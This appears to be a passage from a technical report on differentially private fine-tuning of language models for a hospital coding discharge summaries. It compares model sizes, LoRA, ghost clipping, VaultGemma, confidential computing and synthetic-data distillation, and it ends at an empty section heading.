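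The progress bound for small models assumed the worst case, where the effective dimension r equals d. In general, the share of progress that remains after adding noise is G²/(G² + s²r), where G is the length of the average gradient. For full fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter model, with the same batch of 5,000 and noise multiplier of 1 as before, 0.6% of the progress remains in the worst case. If the effective dimension were one million, 86% would remain.

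*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li et al., 2022) tested this idea and found that a few directions account for most of the gradients during private fine-tuning of language models. For convex problems, the paper also proved error bounds that need not grow with the number of parameters if the gradients are small enough outside a few directions. These results are consistent with the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues, which describes only the hardest datasets.

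That explains why extra parameters need not hurt, but not why larger models lose less accuracy under DP. Yu, Naik and colleagues discuss a possible reason from earlier work on fine-tuning without DP. Researchers had found that training a small number of randomly chosen combinations of parameters recovers most of a model's accuracy, and that larger models need fewer of these combinations, so a larger model may have less left to learn. Yu, Naik and colleagues didn't test this explanation under DP, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

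### Why training from scratch favours small models

McKenna and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained language models under DP from random starting weights. For training runs of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model had about 10⁸ parameters with DP and about 10¹⁰ without it.

Researchers trained BERT models of different sizes with 18 levels of noise and with none, recording the loss throughout. They used these measurements to estimate the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate the noise each combination would need for a given ε and number of people. *VaultGemma* (2025) later refined the method by also modelling the best learning rate.

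The computing budget explains much of the result. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

operations. With 10²² operations and sequences of 512 tokens, a model with 10¹⁰ parameters can process about 330 million sequences, and one with 10⁸ can process 33 billion. Over 10,000 steps, that means batches of 33,000 for the large model and 3.3 million for the small one. Without DP, such huge batches would be mostly wasted. Under DP, they average away the noise. McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, a good run typically uses 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, while the usual advice without DP is 20.

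More computing power helps only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss improved little beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. To train a one-billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations, which is far more data and computing power than any hospital could obtain.

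#### How both results can be true

The scaling-law experiments and the 2021 fine-tuning studies test different things. The scaling laws assume a fixed amount of computation, so using more of it on a larger model leaves less for larger batches. A hospital that downloads a pretrained model benefits from an enormous computation that someone else has already done, without using any of its privacy budget. It only has to do a short fine-tuning run itself. The 2021 studies also didn't hold computation constant across model sizes. With the same batches and number of passes, RoBERTa-Large needs almost three times as much computation as RoBERTa-Base.

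A model trained from scratch also has far more to learn from noisy gradients than a pretrained one. Li and colleagues compared the two on E2E at ε = 8. A pretrained GPT-2 reached a BLEU score of 63.2, while the same model trained from scratch on the same data reached 24.2. Both had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the gap.

If this account is right, large models should have less of an advantage when the private text is unlike anything in their pretraining data. Sun and colleagues' results fit that prediction. The eight-billion-parameter model did best on PSYTAR, the dataset that overlapped most with their stand-in for the pretraining text. On ASYLAX, where they found no overlap, the one-billion-parameter model did best at every ε they tested. But this pattern comes from a handful of small datasets. McKenna and colleagues list fine-tuning as an open question for scaling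 laws, so nobody can yet calculate the best model size for the hospital.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

In Yu, Naik and colleagues' first experiments, full fine-tuning performed badly under DP. RoBERTa-Base scored 53.1% on MNLI, compared with 83.5% for LoRA. They later attributed this to poorly chosen settings and half-precision arithmetic, which saves time by storing numbers with fewer digits. Li and colleagues found that mixed-precision training had caused a bug in the code of an earlier paper that also reported poor results for full fine-tuning. With full precision and larger batches, full fine-tuning scored about 83%. A team whose private training performs very badly should check its settings and arithmetic before concluding that the noise is the cause.

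The remaining gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the task. Across four classification tasks at ε = 6.7, RoBERTa-Large averaged 91.3% with LoRA and 88.6% with full fine-tuning. On E2E at ε = 8, GPT-2 scored about the same with LoRA (63.4) as with full fine-tuning (63.2). This is expected if the effective dimension is small, because removing noise from directions that don't matter then gains little. As with the small models, training too few layers hurt performance. Updating only the top two blocks of GPT-2 gave a score of 26.9.

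Sun and colleagues found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every ε on the two datasets that had no detected overlap with pretraining text, but mostly did worse on the two that had some. They consider the pattern only suggestive. The hospital's notes have presumably never been on the internet, so the pattern slightly favours LoRA here.

LoRA may also make leakage more predictable. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that leakage varied more between models with the same ε under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. The variation also grew with model size, from 117 million to 774 million parameters.

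LoRA also needs far fewer computing resources, so the hospital should try it first. Full fine-tuning is worth comparing if LoRA doesn't perform well enough even when trained without privacy noise.

### A training procedure

The 2021 studies still provide most of the recipe. For the hospital, it could look like this:

1. **Choose a few candidate models.** They should come in several sizes, fit on the hospital's own machines and, if possible, have seen medical text in pretraining. The match matters a lot. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models of similar size to hold conversations, the one pretrained on dialogue had a perplexity of 17.6 at ε = 3. The general one had 19.3 even at ε = 8.
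2. **Make the task resemble pretraining.** The usual way to build a classifier is to put a new, untrained layer on top of the model, which then has to learn that layer from noisy gradients. Li and colleagues instead added "It is [MASK]" to each film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" for the missing word. This raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A hospital using a model that writes text could have it write the diagnosis code.
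3. **Use large batches.** For a fixed number of updates, Li and colleagues found that larger batches almost always helped, at the price of more computation. For a fixed number of passes, larger batches leave fewer updates, so the hospital has to tune the two together. The earlier rule of thumb gives the hospital a batch of about 1,600.
4. **Raise the learning rate.** With fewer updates, each one has to go further. On E2E at ε = 3, the best results came from large batches combined with a high learning rate. The small batches and low rates that are normal without DP did considerably worse.
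5. **Set a small clipping limit.** Li and colleagues got their best results when the limit was so low that it clipped almost every gradient. The exact value may not matter much. In tests of LoRA by Yu, Naik and colleagues, limits from 0.1 to 10 and batches from 200 to 4,000 changed accuracy on film reviews by only 2 points.
6. **Tune on other data.** Li and colleagues chose their settings on E2E and reused them for the remaining tasks. The hospital could tune its smallest candidate on notes from a research collection, which uses none of its privacy budget, and apply the settings to the larger ones.
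7. **Calculate the noise with a tight accountant.** The runs that Li and colleagues label ε = 8 have an ε of about 7 under a more exact calculation. The hospital can use that slack to add less noise for the same ε. It then trains the final model and tests it on notes from patients outside the training data.

Instead of a high learning rate, Ramesh and colleagues used a larger LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the added weights. They raised it from 32 to 512 for their DP runs. They point out that this strengthens the adapted weights without increasing the noise added to the gradients. But the noise still ends up in those weights, so the larger factor also amplifies the noise's effect on the output. Raising the factor is another way to take longer steps, so the hospital should tune it together with the learning rate.

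### Memory and time

Clipping requires computing the length of each record's gradient, and the simplest software stores the whole gradient to do this. For full fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter model, each record's gradient takes 4 GB at four bytes per number. With about 0.53 million LoRA parameters, it takes about 2 MB.

Yu, Naik and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA, both with DP, by training RoBERTa-Large on a V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. Full fine-tuning needed 27.9 GB of memory and 715 seconds for one pass through 67,000 short film reviews, while LoRA needed 6.1 GB and 271 seconds. At that rate, 20 passes would take about four hours with full fine-tuning and about an hour and a half with LoRA.

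*Ghost clipping*, a technique from Li and colleagues, makes full fine-tuning more practical by calculating the length of a gradient without ever storing the gradient itself. For one weight matrix and one record, let a_t be the layer's input at token t and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. The squared length of the record's gradient is then

Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t),

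summed over all pairs of tokens s and t. The software calculates these lengths for every layer and combines them. It then runs a second backward pass in which each record's loss has a weight of min(1, C/length), which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. In tests on GPT-2 models, this used a third of the memory that Opacus needed, and almost as little as training without DP. On a 24 GB card, Opacus couldn't fit GPT-2-Large even with one record at a time.

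Long notes reduce the memory savings. The calculation needs two tables, each with one entry for every pair of tokens. At 512 tokens, the tables hold about 0.5 million numbers in total, compared with 4.2 million for the gradient of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. But discharge summaries in one of Sun and colleagues' datasets averaged 2,726 tokens. At that length, the tables hold about 15 million numbers, so storing the gradient takes less memory. This problem hardly arises with LoRA because its gradients are small.

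Long notes also take longer to process. By the formula for operations, 1,000 steps with 1,600 notes of 2,726 tokens take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for a one-billion-parameter model. This would take about three days on a graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. An eight-billion-parameter model would take 24 days on one card, or three days on eight. LoRA removes some of the computation because it doesn't compute gradients for the fixed weights, but every note still has to pass through the whole model. Shortening the notes or taking fewer steps would reduce the computation more.

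For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one A100, a newer and faster card than the V100, for each DP version of their six-billion-parameter model. Many hospitals can afford runs like these, but they may not be able to afford dozens of them for tuning, which is another reason to tune on the smallest model.

### Newer methods

#### Adding noise in fewer directions

If only a few directions matter, an algorithm could restrict both the training and the noise to those. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, do this in two stages:

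1. Fine-tune all parameters with DP-SGD for one pass, using part of the privacy budget, and save the weights at regular intervals.
2. Find the k directions in which the saved weights moved most, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. By post-processing, this uses no further budget.
3. Start the second stage. For each record, compute the full gradient and keep only its components along those k directions.
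4. Clip these k numbers, add noise to their sum and translate the result back into an update of all parameters. This stage uses the rest of the budget.

If the model is RoBERTa-Base and k is 100, the noise has 100 components instead of 125 million, which makes it about 1,100 times shorter. If the second stage gets half of ε, its noise roughly doubles but is still over 500 times shorter than the noise with 125 million components.

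Zheng and colleagues report accuracy close to that of training without DP and better than that of competing private methods. However, much of the noise that the method removes may have been harmless, and Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning, with good settings and the fill-in-the-word trick, beat an earlier method of this type on all four tasks they tried.

The first stage is also noisy. If the noise is much larger than the signal, the weights may move furthest in random directions, and the second stage would then train in the wrong directions. Zheng and colleagues found that directions from one task can work for another, so the hospital could look for useful directions using public medical text and keep its whole privacy budget for the second stage.

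Memory is a further obstacle. The 100 directions for RoBERTa-Base contain 12.5 billion numbers, or 50 GB at four bytes each. For a one-billion-parameter model, they would take 400 GB. The method also requires computing each record's full gradient before shortening it, so it reduces noise but not memory use, whereas LoRA reduces both.

#### Adjusting the noise during training

RLDP, the method in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the privacy settings while the model trains. A small second network receives statistics such as the loss and the lengths of the gradients. At regular intervals, it sets a new clipping limit for each pair of LoRA matrices and a new overall noise multiplier. It learns by trial and error which settings improve the model most for the privacy budget they use. It tended to set higher clipping limits and more noise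 at first, and to reduce both later.

Khadangi and colleagues tested RLDP on GPT-2, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, with ε from 0.5 to 8. For training text, they turned hospital records of diabetes patients into template sentences such as "gender is Male". RLDP reduced perplexity by an average of 5.4% compared with the best competing method. The reduction was 30.5% for GPT-2 at ε = 0.5 but only 0.9% to 2.0% for Mistral-7B. On average, RLDP matched the best competitor's final result after 29% of the training steps. For Mistral-7B, this cut the time on one V100 from 164 minutes to 29.

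The comparison probably overstates RLDP's advantage. Every method used batches of only 16 records out of about 73,000, far too few for DP, so part of the gain may come from repairing a poor set-up. The training times are also hard to interpret. Three passes through the data in batches of 16 would take about 13,700 updates, but the paper gives 3,600 in one place and 26,880 in another.

A more serious problem is that the stated ε doesn't cover everything the algorithm does. The second network sets the clipping limits and the noise from the noise-free loss and gradient norms. The privacy accounting includes only the noise multiplier and the sampling rate, so ε leaves out whatever the second network's outputs reveal about the records.

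RLDP adds to the problem by clipping each LoRA pair to its own limit and scaling the noise in proportion to that limit. One record can reach the limit in every pair at once, so with m pairs, its total influence relative to the noise is √m times what the privacy accountant assumes. With 24 pairs, the effective noise multiplier is only about a fifth of the stated one.

Attacks on the RLDP models were no more successful than attacks on the others, but such tests can't replace a valid privacy guarantee. The standard remedy for the first problem is to add noise to the statistics and include them in the privacy accounting. For the second, it is to multiply the noise by √m. Either remedy would reduce the reported gain, which is already small for Mistral-7B.

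## Finding what private fine-tuning leaves unprotected

Even a correctly calculated ε covers only the records used in fine-tuning. Tramèr and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) raise three objections to pretraining on public data and then fine-tuning with DP. First, people in the pretraining data get no protection. Second, the usual benchmarks resemble that data too closely to show how well the method works on sensitive records. Third, the best models are so large that their users have to send data to an outside company. Solving one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

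### People in the pretraining data

Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model fills in the right number. The company can truthfully reply that it protected the messages and that the number came from GPT-2's pretraining text. GPT-2 did learn the phone number of a real Peter W., who had included it in a report to the government years earlier.

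Other people never chose to publish the data that models were trained on. GPT-2's pretraining text included the transcript of an online chat whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. The coding assistant Copilot reportedly memorised the key to a cryptocurrency wallet that its owner had uploaded by accident, and another user used it to withdraw money.

Large web datasets contain a lot of such material. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. The collection's face-blurring tool had missed an estimated minimum of 100 million faces. Text archives have similar problems. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords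 and access keys in one month's release of Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause further harm even when the data was already online, because it can reveal the data to people who would never have found the original page. They also worry that people who see a "private" model leak data will stop trusting DP where it does protect them, as in a census.

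This objection mainly limits what the hospital can claim about its model. Every option that starts from a pretrained model has the same gap, including the public model that never trains on the notes, so the objection doesn't favour a small model over a large one. A model that only returns diagnostic codes also has few ways to reveal a stranger's phone number, unless the hospital shares the weights.

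### VaultGemma: pretraining with DP

One remedy is to use DP in pretraining too. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma*, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. By the usual formula, that is about 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than a hospital could afford.

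To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or close copies, while every Gemma model trained without DP produced some.

The price was accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019:

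| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap when they had the models write encyclopedia articles on science topics. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's. The real articles were all newer than GPT-2, but VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

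A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma therefore protects the people in the web data used for pretraining, but it starts with a much weaker model, so the final model will probably be less accurate too.

#### What the guarantee doesn't cover

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence, not a person or a document. According to Google's announcement, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Google adds that protecting whole users would be better where the data can be matched to users.

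Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, group privacy gives a formal ε of 14 instead of 2. For a fact in 13 sequences, the general group formula gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Many of the leaked passwords in Common Crawl are repeated, which makes them the kind of secret this unit protects least.

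Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested such repeated text in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They took 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and prompted the models with the first half of each. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data without DP but has twice as many parameters. One passage VaultGemma completed was a long random-looking code that it was very unlikely to produce by chance.

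Diwan and colleagues point out that this is consistent with Google's guarantee. They couldn't check how often the passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data, and some of the completions may have been predictable. Still, their result shows why Google's finding of no memorisation shouldn't be taken to cover every passage. Google sampled passages evenly, so most of those it tested had probably appeared only once or a few times.

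Two smaller gaps remain. Google built the tokenizer without DP and, more importantly for the hospital, the guarantee doesn't cover data added later. Google DeepMind's product page for *VaultGemma* advertises "custom models that are private by design", but if the hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma without DP, its notes have no protection. If it uses DP, the model has two guarantees, one for sequences of web text and one for patients. For someone who appears in both datasets, the two privacy losses add up.

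### Benchmarks that resemble the pretraining data

Pretraining seems to let models learn privately with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2024, the best private model trained on ImageNet alone had reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. A model first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

However, Tramèr and colleagues note that another model, BASIC-L, scored 85.7% without any training on ImageNet. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the pretrained model had already learned most of what the test requires from web images, leaving little for private training to add. BASIC-L scored only 59.6% on PCam, a medical test in which a model decides whether lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Guessing would score 50%.

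Language benchmarks have the same weakness. The 2021 studies that made large models look promising under DP mostly pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on more web text, whereas discharge summaries are rare online.

#### Evidence from unusual images

Thaker, Setlur and colleagues replied in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (NeurIPS 2024) with experiments on PCam and two satellite image datasets. Without further training, CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, did no better than guessing on PCam and one of the satellite datasets. The researchers compared private training that started from random weights with private training that started from CLIP.

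Starting from CLIP improved accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 67% on the satellite images but only up to 4% on PCam. Linear probing, which keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains only a final layer on its outputs, worked best. For PCam, that layer has only about 1,000 parameters, so DP-SGD adds very little noise in total.

CLIP may already represent the shapes of cells, so private training only has to connect them to the word "tumour". Thaker and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression. If the public and private tasks depend on the same k combinations of d features, the error from private training grows with k instead of the much larger d. Estimating those combinations poorly from the public data adds further error, so the method still fails when the private task needs something the public features lack.

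A larger study of chest X-rays shows how much the match matters. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained the same type of classifier from five starting points on five X-ray datasets. The scores are average AUCs in percent, so 50 means guessing:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with ε ≤ 1 | Fine-tuned without DP |
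|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| 1.7 billion web images, no labels | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP | 77.2 | 84.4 |

Without DP, the four pretrained models were within three points of one another. At ε ≤ 1, the best and worst were 15 points apart, and on the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, they were 31 points apart. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports the general pattern by proving that, in a simple network, the error after private fine-tuning grows as the pretraining data become less like the private data.

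The objection is therefore partly right. Ordinary public pretraining helps with unusual data, but results on familiar data overstate the benefit, especially under a strong privacy guarantee. Findings on images may also not apply to text. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that large language models seem to do well even when the private text is unlike their pretraining text, while the evidence for images is less clear.

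#### Better matches can expose more people

Choosing better-matched pretraining data can make the first problem worse. The chest X-rays that worked so well came from hospital patients, and a model pretrained on them without DP gives those patients no privacy guarantee. According to the review, pretraining data that more closely resemble the private data produce better results but are harder to justify treating as public.

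Pretraining on the X-rays with DP, shown in the last row of the X-ray table, is one solution. At ε ≤ 1, it scored about five points lower than unprotected pretraining on the same images, but still beat everything that used no patient data. If a similar model for clinical text existed, it would suit the hospital better than VaultGemma. Until then, a hospital that downloads a medical model should find out whose records were used to train it.

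It should also test its candidates on real discharge summaries from a research collection, not on film reviews.

### Sending notes to another company

The last objection is close to the hospital's dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues suppose that a small model trained with strong DP can't reach the accuracy the developer needs. The developer can fine-tune a large model with DP, which protects the people in the training data but may force users to send their own data to a cloud service. Or it can fine-tune a small model without DP, which users can run themselves but which may leak the training data.

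In the hospital's case, this trade is between the privacy of past patients, who appear in the training notes but didn't write them, and that of future patients, whose notes the finished model will code. Sending future patients' notes out for years could expose more people than the training did.

#### Open and closed models

Whether this happens depends partly on whether the model is open or closed. Anyone can download an open model's weights, while a closed model runs only on its provider's computers. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compared private LoRA and similar methods on open models with four methods for closed ones.

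The methods for closed models put private examples into the prompt instead of changing the weights. In one of them, DP-ICL, the data owner does the following:

1. Split the private examples into about 100 groups and build a prompt from each.
2. Send every new question to the provider once with each prompt.
3. Combine the answers by a noisy vote and show the user only the result.

DP limits what the user can learn about the examples from the result, but the provider sees the examples and the question in full. Each question also uses some of the privacy budget, so the system can answer only a limited number of them.

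The table gives the main results at ε = 8. Accuracy is the share of film reviews classified correctly, and ROUGE-L measures how much a summary of a chat overlaps with one written by a person.

| Model and method | Score | Training cost | Cost of 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, DP-ICL (closed) | 96% accuracy | $0 | $138 |
| Llama 3 8B, private LoRA (open) | 96% accuracy | $27.60 | $0.78 |
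| GPT-3 Davinci, DP-ICL (closed) | 31.8 ROUGE-L | $0 | $666 |
| BART-Large, private LoRA (open) | 39.1 ROUGE-L | $3.63 | $0.80 |

BART-Large has 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3 Davinci. Larger open models did even better. Mixtral, with 45 billion parameters, scored 44.7 on the chat summaries. The open models' advantage probably doesn't come from having seen the test data in pretraining. Pythia 6.9B's training data are known and exclude the classification datasets, yet it averaged 89.4% on four of those tasks, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

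The accuracy comparison is less decisive than it looks. The best closed result, an average of 84.5% for Claude 2.1, came from a method with an ε below 0.3. The best open model averaged 90.3%, but at ε = 8. Hanke and colleagues also compared methods at small ε, but with a much weaker closed model. All of these models are now old. Who sees the data hasn't changed, because that depends on where the model runs.

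Another closed-model method, DP-OPT, avoids showing the training data to the provider. An open model on the data owner's machine writes a prompt under DP, and only that prompt goes to the closed model. New questions still go to the provider. A hospital that can run an open model could fine-tune it instead.

Hanke and colleagues based their cost estimates for open models on the price of rented cloud hardware. A hospital that rents this hardware is again relying on an outside company, even though no AI provider is involved.

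#### Large models on the hospital's own machines

Tramèr and colleagues were thinking mainly of people with phones and laptops. A hospital can buy a server, and by 2026 one server could run very large open models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 120-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia B200 graphics card and a 397-billion-parameter model on eight cards in the same server. The smaller model fits on one card because its weights use about half a byte per parameter, or 60 GB in total, and the card has 183 GB of usable memory.

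These are expensive data-centre cards, and training a model takes more memory than running it. But the hospital doesn't need a model of that size to match the results above. Models with seven or eight billion parameters did well in Hanke and colleagues' tests, and they fit on much cheaper cards. The hospital could also use a large model once to train a smaller one for daily work. The objection therefore mostly no longer applies to organisations with their own servers, though it still applies to people who want to run the largest models on their phones.

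#### Confidential computing

A hospital without suitable hardware can rent a server with confidential computing. The processor and graphics cards keep the data encrypted in memory and on the connections between them, with keys that the cloud company's software can't read. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it loaded, which the hospital checks before sending any notes. The hospital must also check the program itself, because an attestation doesn't prove that the program keeps no copies.

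In 2024, Tramèr and colleagues still doubted that such systems could handle models with billions of parameters, but these systems now can. Asad and Grunseid, from the company Confidential.ai, served a 229-billion-parameter model on four cards and lost only about 1.5% of the speed, though poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight cards was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the cards, so a LoRA run that fits on one card should lose less. They didn't test training with DP. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on a single confidential cloud card of an older type.

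Neither benchmark shows that the protection works. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that requires control of the operating system and a cheap device placed between a memory chip and its slot. After about three minutes, the protection is no longer trustworthy. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's graphics cards, and that Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop.

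Confidential computing protects the notes well against other customers, remote intruders and curious administrators, but not against a cloud company determined to read them, because the company has physical access to the servers and controls the operating system. The hospital still needs a contract that forbids the company from reading the notes and a provider it has reason to trust. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data would remove the need for trust, but they were still several orders of magnitude too slow for large models when Tramèr and colleagues revised their paper.

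### A checklist

Before choosing a set-up, the hospital should write down:

- **Whose data each guarantee covers.** List every dataset that went into the model, including any medical text from pretraining. Next to each, put its ε, δ and privacy unit, or "none".
- **Who can see the notes during training.** Include cloud companies, contractors and anyone with access to backups or logs.
- **Who can see new notes when the model is in use.** Ask the same about the model's answers.

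For the main set-ups, the answers look like this:

| Set-up | People DP covers | Who can see notes in training | Who can see new notes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, DP fine-tuning in-house | Patients in the notes | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
| VaultGemma, DP fine-tuning in-house | Patients in the notes; web text only per sequence | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
| VaultGemma, ordinary fine-tuning in-house | Web text only per sequence | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
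| Open model, DP fine-tuning on a rented server | Patients in the notes | Hospital staff and the cloud company | Hospital staff and the cloud company |
| The same with confidential computing | Patients in the notes | Hospital staff; the cloud company only by attacking the hardware | Hospital staff; the cloud company only by attacking the hardware |
| Closed model with DP-ICL | Patients in the examples, but not against the provider | Hospital staff and the provider | Hospital staff and the provider |
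| Closed model with DP-OPT | Patients in the examples, also against the provider | Hospital staff | Hospital staff and the provider |

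## Using a large private model to train a small one

A large model fine-tuned on the notes under DP may meet the hospital's accuracy threshold but cost too much to run on every note. The hospital can instead use it as a teacher for a small student model and put only the student into daily use. The teacher can write artificial notes for the student to train on. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token.

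### Training on synthetic notes

The first route has four steps:

1. Put each note's diagnosis codes in front of it, for example "Codes: pneumonia, type 2 diabetes".
2. Fine-tune the large model on these notes with DP-SGD, so that it learns to write a note that fits the codes.
3. Give the model lists of codes and have it write a note for each.
4. Train the small model in the ordinary way to predict the codes from the synthetic notes.

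Steps 3 and 4 don't use the text of the real notes, so the post-processing property of differential privacy applies. If the teacher has an ε of 4, the synthetic notes and the student also have an ε of 4, however many notes the teacher generates.

This makes the student much easier to train. It needs no clipping, noise or huge batches, and the hospital can try hundreds of settings on the synthetic notes without adding to the privacy loss. Staff can also read the notes to look for mistakes. In their guide to synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues write that releasing such data exposes less than releasing the teacher. An attacker can prompt the teacher with the start of a patient's record to try to get the rest, but can't prompt a fixed dataset.

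The lists of codes in step 3 can leak information, though. Flemings and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation*, took such labels from the private dataset and left the resulting small privacy loss out of ε. This does little harm when the labels are restaurant star ratings, but a hospital's labels are diagnoses, and reusing a patient's full list of codes would copy it into the synthetic data. The hospital should draw the codes from public statistics, or from its own counts with noise added, which uses a small part of the privacy budget.

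### How DP changes the text

Çano and Habernal tested what DP does to synthetic text. They fine-tuned five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on interviews about causes of death, book summaries and Reddit posts about mental health. They trained each model at ε = 1, 5 and 10, and without DP. The table gives the range across three of the models. The last two rows show how well a small classifier did after training on the synthetic text.

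| | Real text | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per interview | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Tokens per book summary | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 |
| Tokens per Reddit post | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Accuracy on cause of death | 89% | 87–88% | 84–87% |
| Accuracy on book genre | 47% | 31–40% | 9–10% |

At ε = 1, the texts were 43% to 83% shorter than those written without DP. (The paper gives the smallest drop as 77% because it divides by the shorter length.) Grammar and variety declined less. In the book summaries, for example, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 43–45% to 31–34%. Quality improved as ε rose to 5 and 10.

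The two classification results differ so much because the cause of death appeared by name in over 95% of the interviews, and even a short, clumsy text can include a word like "malaria". The genre almost never appeared by name in the book summaries, and there were 227 genres to choose from. Coding discharge summaries is probably somewhere in between, since the main diagnosis usually appears by name in a note but others may only be implied.

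The study probably overstates the damage for a well-run project, because it used batches of 8 or 16 and only 6,000 to 14,194 training records, and DP-SGD works much better with large batches and more data. But its texts were short. According to the synthetic-data guide, most research on private synthetic text has been limited to a few hundred tokens, while discharge summaries can run to thousands.

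### Which ε is realistic

Ponomareva and colleagues report that research and production systems widely use values of ε up to 10 for synthetic data. They consider an ε of 1 or less impractical for large language models trained under DP to generate text, because the quality is too poor. So the hospital's limit of 1.1 per patient would probably rule out the first route, but its fallback limit of 4 might allow it.

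For a small ε, or with fewer than about 5,000 records, the guide recommends private evolution, which doesn't train the large model at all:

1. A public model writes a pool of candidate notes from a general description.
2. Each real note votes for the candidate most similar to it, and the algorithm adds noise to the vote counts.
3. The public model rewrites the winners in several ways, and the notes vote again.

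The real notes influence only the noisy votes, so the method can work at an ε below 1. However, it can only select from text that the public model can already write. If the hospital's notes are full of local abbreviations, the model might not produce any candidates that resemble them. Writing good prompts is also difficult when nobody is allowed to read the private notes.

A third method adapts DP-ICL to write notes one token at a time, and each token uses some of the privacy budget. At ε = 10, the guide estimates that 1,000 private records yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each. At that rate, the hospital's 50,000 notes would yield about 1,250, each far shorter than a typical discharge summary.

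Real deployments of the first route are hard to find, and the guide calls applications of DP synthetic data "still nascent". It describes a related approach for language models on phones, in work from 2024 and 2025. Large public models generate the text, and a small model trained under DP, with fewer than 10 million parameters, selects and reweights it so that it resembles what users type. The large models have no access to the private data. Developers have tested the resulting models on live users, which is better evidence than a benchmark, but suggesting words on a phone is much easier than coding medical notes.

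### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

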